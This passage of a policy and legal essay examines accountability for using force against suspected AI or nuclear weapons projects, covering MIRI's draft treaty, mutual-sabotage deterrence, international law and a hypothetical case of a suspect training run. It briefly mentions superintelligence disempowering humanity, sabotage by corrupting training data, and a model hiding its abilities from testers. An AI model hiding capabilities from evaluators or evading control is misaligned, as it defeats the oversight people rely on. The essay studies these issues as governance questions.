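The condemnation of 1981 did not deter Israel from another preventive strike. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria, and the government avoided a hearing by not publicly admitting the raid until 2018. IAEA inspectors visited the site in 2008 and found traces of uranium, although Syria had cleared away the ruins. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The case shows that an impartial review can favour the attacker by upholding the factual basis for a preventive strike. But the agency reached its conclusion years after the raid, and Israel, which saw no need for a review, had never submitted a claim.

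The United States voted for Resolution 487, which condemned the Osirak raid, but in 2025 it bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran cited the resolution in its complaint to the UN that June. The precedent gave Iran a good legal argument but did not protect it from attack.

Review of the Iraq war had more effect, mostly inside the governments that had made the mistakes. In August 2013 David Cameron wanted to join American strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. His government published an intelligence assessment and a summary of its legal position before asking the House of Commons for support, which was close to advance justification. The government lost by 285 votes to 272, and Britain did not take part. Many members spoke of Iraq in the debate, but it is unclear how much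 the Butler review influenced them, because the failure to find any weapons would have made them suspicious anyway. Asking the Commons first did not become binding, and in April 2018 Theresa May joined strikes on Syria without doing so.

American intelligence agencies also tightened their standards after Iraq. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not have explained a strike on Iran's facilities after that assessment. The review of the Iraq war therefore seems to have helped prevent an attack on Iran, because Bush thought he needed evidence the public would believe. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Trump told reporters that June that she was wrong, and two days later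 the United States bombed Iran.

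## What accountability do proposals for stopping AI projects by force contain?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran without any agreed procedure for judging their claims. Some researchers who think governments may one day have to destroy an AI project want to settle the procedure in advance. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It contains a draft agreement that would bar every signatory from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article XII would let signatories take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes, against anyone who tried to build it. No government has adopted the draft, which Scher and colleagues offer as an example for negotiators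 to rework.

### Why some authors would use force

Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and they cannot reliably choose a system's goals. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would permanently disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and consider that risk far too high to accept.

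One such system built anywhere would be enough, so an agreement that bound only willing states would fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME in 2023 that the members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, this assumes that outsiders can tell when a project is nearing a dangerous level and that stopping the project would hold back superintelligence.

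Governments that doubt the extinction argument could still have a motive to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state in full control of a superintelligence might be able to dominate all other countries, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. A government that only wanted to protect its own lead in AI could therefore attack a rival's project and claim to be saving humanity, which is a good reason to have somebody check such claims.

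### What Article XII permits

A signatory may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. The draft doesn't define credible evidence. The state that wants to act judges its own evidence and needs nobody's approval. Article XII bases this permission on the right of self-defence, though that right may not extend that far. Only the prohibited work has to be under way or imminent, not the harm, so a government could invoke the article years before anyone could build a superintelligence.

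Article II makes the evidence easier to assess by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits on AI development without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. The main limit is on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, set at 10²⁴ floating-point operations. With access to a data centre's records, investigators could often establish whether a training run had crossed that limit, whereas they could never have proved what Saddam Hussein would eventually have done with a bomb.

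The presumption also covers much harmless work. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and it is plainly not a superintelligence. A country outside the agreement that trained a similar model would meet the test for a Protective Action. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and that better methods have cut the amount needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. These are sensible reasons to set a cautious limit for monitoring, but weaker reasons to presume, when deciding whether to bomb a country, that it was trying to build a superintelligence.

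Under the draft, force is meant to be a last resort. A state should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. "Emergencies and time-sensitive situations" are exempt, though, and a government that fears sudden progress in AI can call almost any situation time-sensitive. In its *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, MIRI says signatories must refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. But the draft requires only that other measures come first. A state doesn't have to wait to see whether they work, so it could impose sanctions one day and attack the next.

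The limits on an operation's aims are stricter. A state may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or broader military objectives. This would exclude the kind of war that Lee and Banta considered most harmful. Signatories must also minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

### The public statement and the end of an action

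The acting state must publish a Protective Action Statement when it begins the action, or "as soon as security permits". In the statement, it must explain the protective purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, list the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they are met.

This is an improvement on the letters about Iran, because a state that has named its target and its conditions for stopping can't easily change them later. But the statement need not include evidence, so a government could comply in full just by announcing that a data centre was being used to develop superintelligence and that it would stop using force once the data centre was out of action.

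An action must end without delay once the coalition of signatories certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, the target's chips or other assets have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The coalition's technical body would presumably issue the certificate. But the United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so either could apparently prolong its own operation by vetoing the certificate.

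### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for the use of force. A state that signs therefore consents in advance to an attack on its own territory, much as it would under a precommitment regime.

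Buchanan and Keohane's proposal lets a legitimate government revoke its consent. Under the MIRI draft, a state can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These conditions prevent the last-minute revocation that made precommitment unsuitable for weapons programmes. They also mean consent does less to justify an attack, since a country that never signed is exposed to the same treatment.

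A country that never signed has not promised to refrain from retaliating, either. Signatories have promised this only for actions that meet the requirements, and a government under attack has to choose its response before anyone has reviewed whether the attack meets them. If China struck an American data centre, the president would have to decide within hours whether the strike was "measured". The promise might help a government that already wanted a reason not to escalate, but it is unlikely to restrain one that believed the Chinese evidence was false.

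### Deadlines and sanctions under Article XI

Article XI gives signatories a way to settle suspicions before anybody uses force. A state notifies the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and 5 days to clarify. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 10 days. They chose shorter deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

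If the answer is unsatisfactory, the concerned state can ask the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the suspected state has 24 hours to grant access. Both states must approve the inspectors, which gives the suspected state some protection against a biased team.

When the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions on a state's AI activities, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The same procedure covers complaints that a state has misused Article XII. Losing AI hardware could be a severe penalty for a state that had attacked a competitor to get ahead.

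But the deadlines apply only between signatories. A country outside the agreement gets no formal notice of the accusation and no guaranteed chance to answer it, although it is the most likely target if most major powers have joined. The 2004 scheme would at least have required the attacker to present its evidence to the Security Council, where the target's friends could question it.

### Who reviews a Protective Action?

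The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action for compliance with Article XII. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or improperly targeted, it can impose the penalties in Article XI.

The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could admit others later, but MIRI's *Summary* describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two. All "proactive" decisions would require consensus. The draft doesn't define "proactive", and it has no rule that a member must stand aside when the Council reviews that member's conduct. If a finding against the United States counts as a proactive decision, as seems natural, it would need an American vote. Either member could then also block a finding against an ally.

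MIRI calls the Council a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. The Council could not be neutral about a strike by one of its own members, though it might well be neutral in a quarrel between two small countries that affected neither superpower. It has only two members, so requiring the acting member to abstain would leave that member's main rival as the sole judge. An impartial review needs other states on the panel.

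Including a rival superpower has some value. Each superpower would keep gathering its own intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it received. China could therefore test an American claim against independent evidence, which few of the governments that supported the invasion of Iraq could do. It could presumably also publish its doubts, but it could not turn them into a finding.

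Even an impartial panel would struggle to judge whether a strike was proportionate, because the feared harm is so large. With about 8 billion people alive, a strike that kills 100 saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in 80 million, and nobody could establish whether a particular training run had raised the risk by that much. To be useful, the panel would have to concentrate on questions it could answer, such as whether the run took place, whether it exceeded the limit and whether the attacker had ignored an offer of inspection.

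| | 2004 scheme | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Case made beforehand | Evidence and questions before the Security Council, then a democratic coalition if a veto blocks the war | No hearing required |
| Prior approval | Required | Not required |
| Public explanation | Part of the hearing | A statement at the start or once security permits, with no duty to give evidence |
| Reviewer | Impartial commission | Executive Council, initially the United States and China |
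| Main questions | Were the claims true, and was the force proportionate? | Was the action necessary, proportionate and properly targeted? |
| Investigators' access | Promised by the attacker in its contract | No special right of access after a strike |
| Penalties | Compensation and loss of control over occupied territory | Extra monitoring or restrictions, loss of AI hardware, sanctions |
| Escrow | Yes | None |
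| Compensation for a wrongful attack | Yes | None |
| Who can block an adverse finding | Seven Security Council members, if the Council has agreed to treat the vote as procedural | Apparently either Executive Council member |

The version of Article XII on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also requires the Executive Council to report on each Protective Action to the Conference of the Parties, to which all signatories belong. The November 2025 paper omits this duty, and restoring it would be an easy way to improve the draft. A superpower could still block a finding against itself, but it would have to do so in front of every other member.

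Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, among others, as precedents for Protective Actions. These are precedents for attacking a suspected weapons programme, but not for reviewing the attack afterwards.

### Should a treaty mention force at all?

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's TIME article, titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a critic objected that such an agreement would be an unprecedented endorsement of force. The critic wrote that states have sometimes used force against nuclear proliferation, but never with an agreement as heavy-handed as "let's sign a treaty to bomb anyone we think has a reactor".

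Scher and colleagues accept that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force implicit. They made it explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because a written clause can include limits. The argument about limits seems right, since an unwritten understanding can't contain a ban on regime change or a duty to publish a statement. But the clause also gives governments a document to cite when they attack, and the MIRI draft grants the permission much more firmly than it provides for the review. A government that expected to control the review might welcome the clause for that reason.

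### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a ban without the threat of force would fail, but they argue that the threat already exists without a treaty. In their view, large AI projects are hard to hide and defend, so any state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They think it could stabilise relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations", as long as governments recognise the situation.

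Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes their argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. This helps explain why it contains so little accountability, since a forecast that states will sabotage one another doesn't need a procedure for deciding when they may. On this account, a state can expect an attack if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk, and nobody has to establish whether the belief is reasonable.

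Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendations would still make mistakes less likely. They say governments should make clear in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a project complied, without revealing its secrets.

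These measures put the burden of proof on the suspected state, which has to open its data centres to avoid an attack, while the attacker never has to present a case. The proposed form of deterrence also doesn't provide for a public statement, a later review or compensation. Review would be especially difficult because the preferred method is covert sabotage rather than open attack, and a state can't explain an operation while hiding its part in it. Israel avoided a hearing over its 2007 raid on Syria in much the same way. But sabotage that damages only computers kills nobody, so an unjustified operation does far less harm than an unjustified air strike. That advantage disappears if the victim mistakes the sabotage for the start of a war.

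Critics of MAIM have concentrated on whether it would work. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI development has no equally obvious moment at which a rival must respond. The computation limit in the MIRI draft is an attempt to create one by agreement.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM can deter only governments that already believe in it. A leader who doesn't realize that rivals will respond may press on and provoke an attack. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of escalation, so the objection alone is not an argument for doing without deterrence.

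Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt. They also think such threats require security that is strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Scher later helped write the MIRI draft, so the rating favours the approach he prefers, but the point about security doesn't depend on it.

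Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as an imminent danger to their survival, and that stabilising measures could make those threats safer. If they are right about what states would do, the case for review becomes stronger, because governments have reason to regulate a practice that nobody can prevent. Their list of stabilising measures could include an inquiry after each suspected attack.

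### Could fear of conflict be enough?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that no rational government would want one. The race could provoke a war, the winner could lose control of the superintelligence, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the winner's own political system. Once leaders understood this, fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

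Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state wants to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Because each state needs so little confidence in the other, they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

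The result depends heavily on how leaders value winning. Suppose a government values racing alone at 12, because it trusts its engineers to keep control and expects to dominate the world. Racing is then worth 1 + 11q, which exceeds 10q however trustworthy the rival is. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty could change the government's mind. Scher and colleagues want force available against leaders like this, who wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as a benefit.

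In Katzke and Futerman's account, fear of attack restrains states. They expect a government that sees a rival's project as a threat to its survival to consider a limited strike, hoping to contain the war that follows. Their argument suggests that leaders who understood the danger would seldom need to use force. Even if they are right, it would still be necessary to decide who would judge an attack if a leader ordered one.

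### Proposals of 2026

Most of the newer proposals avoid the subject. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* keeps cyber and military action as a final step, subject to review by the Executive Council. By contrast, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a limit on computation agreed by China and the members of NATO, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The possible responses to a violation that he describes include sanctions and referral to the Security Council, but not military force.

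Finke also describes an alternative in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI hardware and can halt a project by withholding them. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches but left them out of their own draft. A state that hands over a key consents in advance to having its project stopped, and stopping it this way destroys nothing. The keys would work only on hardware that a state had declared, and their use would still need a procedure for review, because a government could shut down a competitor's data centres on a false claim. But a wrongful shutdown would be easier to reverse than a bombing, and compensation would be easier to calculate.

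The most prominent government initiative is British. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister wanted to negotiate a global agreement on AI and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

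*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the proposed compact. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. The announcement does not mention force or say what would happen to a country that broke the compact. The G20's existing AI Prosperity Compact is even less relevant, because its objectives, as published by the G20 Research Group, are voluntary and include training, apprenticeships and sharing good practice.

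The Manchester Compact could still affect a later decision about force. Experts who had examined a developer before a crisis could tell other governments whether an accusation against it was plausible. Nobody could do that for Iran's new enrichment plant, because inspectors had not yet visited it when the bombing began in June 2025. But countries that feared an attack would have reason to keep the experts away, just as Iran now has reason to refuse inspections, unless the compact barred governments from using the experts' reports to choose targets.

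## Could such a scheme legitimate force against an AI project without a Council mandate?

Article XII of the MIRI draft permits force on grounds of self-defence, so a coalition relying on it would need no Council mandate. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every party, and that its scale and speed mean self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Lawyers would usually call these actions preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the prohibited work may be years away from harming anyone.

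### Does building superintelligence count as an armed attack?

Article 51 of the Charter applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who also accept force against an imminent attack still require an attacker. The accident that Scher and colleagues fear has none, because it begins with engineers who build a system they believe is safe and then lose control of it. The nearest precedent is the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. Its fallout reached much of Europe, and no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it.

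The International Court of Justice has treated intention as relevant. In 2003 it rejected the American claim that attacks on shipping justified destroying Iranian oil platforms, partly because it found no evidence that Iran had aimed its alleged minelaying specifically at the United States.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were thinking of economic and military competition, not extinction. But even a danger of extinction would not create a right of self-defence without an attacker. The size of the danger affects how much force would be proportionate once that right exists.

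The self-defence claim is stronger against a government that wants superintelligence as a weapon than against a developer who sincerely expects to benefit everyone and has no plan to attack. If the government's leaders had decided to use the finished system to disable other countries' nuclear forces, they would be planning an attack, and the dispute would be about imminence, as it was over Osirak.

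A state might instead plead necessity, as Hungary did in the dispute over the dams. Necessity requires a grave and imminent peril but no attacker, so it fits an accident better. However, under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may never depart from. Lawyers generally count the ban on aggression as one. Some would allow the plea for a very small operation that breaks Article 2(4) without amounting to aggression, but this is unsettled.

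Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They derive the duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers dispute the principle's exact content. If they are right, a government that lets a dangerous project go unregulated is breaking international law. Other states could then demand compliance and take countermeasures, but countermeasures may not lawfully involve force. The precautionary principle would also count against an attack that might start an uncontrollable war.

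International law leaves more room for sabotage. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting an AI system's training data would probably not count as a use of force, so a state that did this would not need to plead self-defence. It would still have to respect the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. By their test, sabotage may be coercive if its purpose is to dictate the target's choices. Slowing a competitor might not be coercive, but forcing a country to abandon its AI programme looks much more like coercion. Corrupting the training data of a system that might already have the wrong goals could also make it more dangerous.

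### What can an agreement change?

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members of an AI agreement could promise one another not to call a strike an act of aggression, but a non-member they bombed would keep its rights under Article 2(4) and its right to defend itself.

The members also could not override the Charter among themselves. Under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. If a member attacked a data centre and the Security Council ordered sanctions against that member, the others would have to impose them, despite their promise in Article XII not to. A treaty that permitted aggression would also be void because it would conflict with a peremptory norm.

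Consent is a stronger justification for using force against a country that has signed. Corn and Jensen note that force used with a state's consent does not violate Article 2(4). But a government that invites foreign troops normally wants them there when they arrive. Under Article XII, a signatory would consent in advance to an attack that it would probably oppose when it happened.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane answer the objection that a state cannot consent to force against itself by saying that the contract they propose is with the people, and that the interveners would fight only a regime that had taken power from the people. That answer fails for an agreement on AI, because the government that signed it may also be the one that breaks it, with its voters' support.

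The threat of force could even undermine the consent. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. A country that joined to avoid being bombed could later argue that the treaty was void. Lawyers generally don't extend the article to economic pressure, so a coalition would face less legal risk if it used trade and access to AI services to recruit members.

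Withdrawal weakens consent further. Scher and colleagues would keep former members subject to Protective Actions, and cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent. The Security Council imposed those sanctions under Chapter VII, so they are a precedent for acting with a mandate. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, so states can disagree about who is still a member even when an agreement has an exit clause.

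If negotiators left out the exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would generally bar a state from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implied such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a state, and Finke suggests that this might happen if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members had. He recommends allowing exit on four months' notice, which is about how long the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took. Scher and colleagues would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender chips, but a government that feared such a rival would have a strong reason to ignore both requirements.

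Advance consent works better for measures milder than an attack. Scher and colleagues mention that states could put their most important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if a state withdrew. The host would act on its own territory, so it would not need to use force against the owner.

### A suspected training run

An example shows what accountability could add where force is not legally permitted. Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, but Norland, a middle-sized country without nuclear weapons, has not. Satellites show a new building there that draws about 30 megawatts, and shipping records suggest that smugglers have brought in 20,000 advanced AI chips. An engineer who has fled Norland says a company there is training a model with far more than the 10²⁴ operations the agreement allows. Norland's government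 replies that the building houses a commercial AI service, and Russia promises to veto any resolution authorising force.

If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs 10¹⁹. It passes the limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. After 100 days it will have performed about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 86 times the limit. The coalition therefore can't expect to hold a hearing before Norland crosses the limit. It has to show that the rest of the run is dangerous and that waiting would be unsafe.

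The evidence is weaker than it looks because the accusation rests mainly on one defector, as the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories did. Satellites and shipping records can show that the chips exist, but not whether they are running an old model for customers or training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference.

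Delaying an attack to hold a hearing is riskier the closer training is to finishing. Norland can't easily move 20,000 chips and their power supply, so a week of debate early in the run does little harm. A finished model is much easier to hide. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A hearing that begins near the end of training could give Norland time to send copies abroad, and bombing the building would then achieve little.

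The coalition should therefore begin by asking Norland to pause. Developers regularly save unfinished models during training, so a company that stops for two weeks loses that computing time but very little of its earlier work. Inspectors could confirm the pause while other governments examined the evidence. A refusal would strengthen the case but not prove it, because a government might also be protecting trade secrets or fear that the inspectors would help the coalition choose targets.

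### Could outsiders check secret evidence in time?

The coalition would have an unusual reason for secrecy, since explaining why Norland's training method is dangerous might help others copy it. Reviewers could examine the evidence in private, and recent work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives some idea of how well this might work.

In October 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company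 and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR about what it contains.

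Access did help the evaluators disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because a staff survey was too small and coarse to show much. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Much of the private evidence on acceleration also had several plausible interpretations. A panel that saw all the coalition's files could still disagree about whether Norland had crossed a line, especially if the line was defined by a level of danger rather than a number of operations.

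The terms of outside reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, and except where it notes otherwise, none of them withheld anything important to its conclusions. Secrecy need not prevent useful outside scrutiny. But companies that invite evaluators in have already decided to cooperate, and Norland has not.

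Speed is the greater problem. In eleven weeks, Norland's cluster would perform about 67 times the permitted number of operations. A panel with staff and security clearances already in place could work faster than METR, which was answering a harder question than whether a training run existed. The panel would mainly need the coalition's own intelligence, and the coalition would have little ground to object to delays it caused by withholding it. The attacker should also have no veto over publication. It could ask the panel to keep details secret, but the panel would disclose whether its verdict depended on them.

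### Who decides, and what would they attack?

With the United States and China on the same side, only Britain, France or Russia could veto a mandate, so the coalition would have better prospects in the Council than most states that want a preventive war. It should go there first. If Russia vetoed the mandate, the MIRI draft would let any member act on its own judgement, while the 2004 scheme would require another hearing and vote.

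A coalition led by both superpowers would have more sociological legitimacy than the democratic coalition that Buchanan and Keohane abandoned. But Norland would have a serious complaint about fairness. The limit applies to new training, so coalition members could keep using models they had trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations while forbidding Norland to train its own. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Norland's complaint would be weaker if it had refused a fair offer of that kind. Countries that neither own leading AI companies nor fear Norland should also have a majority on the panel that decides.

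If the panel approved force, the coalition would have reason to cut the building's power before considering bombing the servers. Cutting the power would stop the training, probably kill fewer people, and preserve the records for the later review. Bombing could destroy the only proof of what the chips had been doing. But Norland might restore the power within weeks.

Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf show how much such strikes can harm civilians. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and another attack damaged a third in Bahrain, possibly by accident. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery services, and the sites there were still not working normally ten days later. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran,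 as Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

These attacks are not precedents for a right to stop AI development by force. They took place in a war that had already begun, and Just Security examines only the law on how states may fight. That law binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so whether a target was lawful doesn't settle whether the state had a right to go to war. Moffet and Travers think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security finds no public evidence that armed forces were using the buildings, but it is more cautious because the answer depends on whether they were and on what Iran knew.

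The same law would restrict which buildings the coalition could attack. A building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Hypothetical contributions do not count, and if in doubt, the attacker must presume the building is civilian. A commercial laboratory whose model might accidentally escape control contributes nothing to Norland's armed forces. Bombing it could therefore be unlawful even with a Council mandate, unless Norland's army was using the site or planned to. Article XII, however, permits the destruction of AI hardware whether or not it serves a military purpose.

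### What could the reviewers establish?

Suppose the coalition cuts the power, the training stops, and Norland lets reviewers in after the coalition promises not to use their findings for further attacks. The reviewers could judge some of the coalition's claims much more easily than others.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Norland had the chips | Serial numbers, sales records, inspection of the building | Norland may move them |
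| The training run exceeded the limit | Computer logs, saved versions of the model, power records | Either side may have destroyed them |
| Norland hid the project | Shipping documents, staff testimony, refused inspections | Commercial secrecy can look similar |
| The coalition could not wait | Progress of the run, plans to copy the model | Reviewers must judge what delay would have cost |
| The finished system would have been catastrophic | Tests on the unfinished model, experts' estimates | Nobody can observe the system |

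The last claim is the reason for the operation. Reviewers in Iraq could search for weapons and find none, but Norland's model would be unfinished, and it would be absurd to complete it to find out whether it was dangerous. Reviewers could test a saved version, but if it seemed harmless, the coalition could answer that the danger would have appeared later in training or that the model was hiding its abilities.

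Past training runs are only a weak guide to the danger of Norland's. Companies have already trained models with more than 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations without catastrophe, so the size of Norland's run is not by itself a reason to think it would have been catastrophic. But training methods improve, and if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, after five years the same run would match one 243 times as large using today's methods.

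Reviewers could still judge whether the coalition had reasoned honestly. If its experts had recorded their estimates separately before the attack, reviewers could check whether leaders had reported the full range or only the most frightening figure. The public would learn something true about the case for force from a report that ten experts put the chance of catastrophe between 0.01 and 20 percent, but it would not learn which expert was right.

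### If the developers believe it is safe

Norland's engineers sincerely think their project is safe, and perhaps have tests that seem to support them. McMahan's work on liability suggests that sincerity alone may not protect them. In one of his examples, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through a freak accident and is about to kill a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because he chose an activity he knew carried a small risk to others.

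The engineers arguably bear more responsibility than the driver. They know that many experts consider their work dangerous and that most countries have banned it, and they have gone ahead without the consent of the people they may be endangering. However, the pedestrian can see the car coming, while the coalition can't be sure that the model is dangerous. If the model would have been safe, the engineers were not about to kill anyone, and their only fault was to take a risk that others feared. On Fabre's definition, an attack is justified only if the facts as well as the evidence support it, so the coalition's attack would have been unjustified.

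The government's responsibility depends partly on what it knew. If Druzin and colleagues are right about the duty to regulate, leaders who had ignored a specific warning would have committed the kind of earlier wrong McMahan looks for in cases about weapons programmes. Breaking the coalition's limit would not be enough to count as such a wrong, because Norland had never accepted the limit.

Guards, cleaners and people in nearby houses have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, so the coalition would owe compensation for killing them even if the review found in its favour. Attacking at night after a warning would reduce deaths, but the warning would also help the company save a copy of its model elsewhere.

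### Penalties when the stakes are enormous

In the earlier illustration of Buchanan and Keohane's penalties, a state whose claim proved false had a 0.5 probability of facing a penalty of 40. Suppose a coalition member believes Norland's project has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and values preventing that catastrophe at 10,000. The expected benefit of attacking is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, and the expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.5 × 40, or 19.8, so the member attacks.

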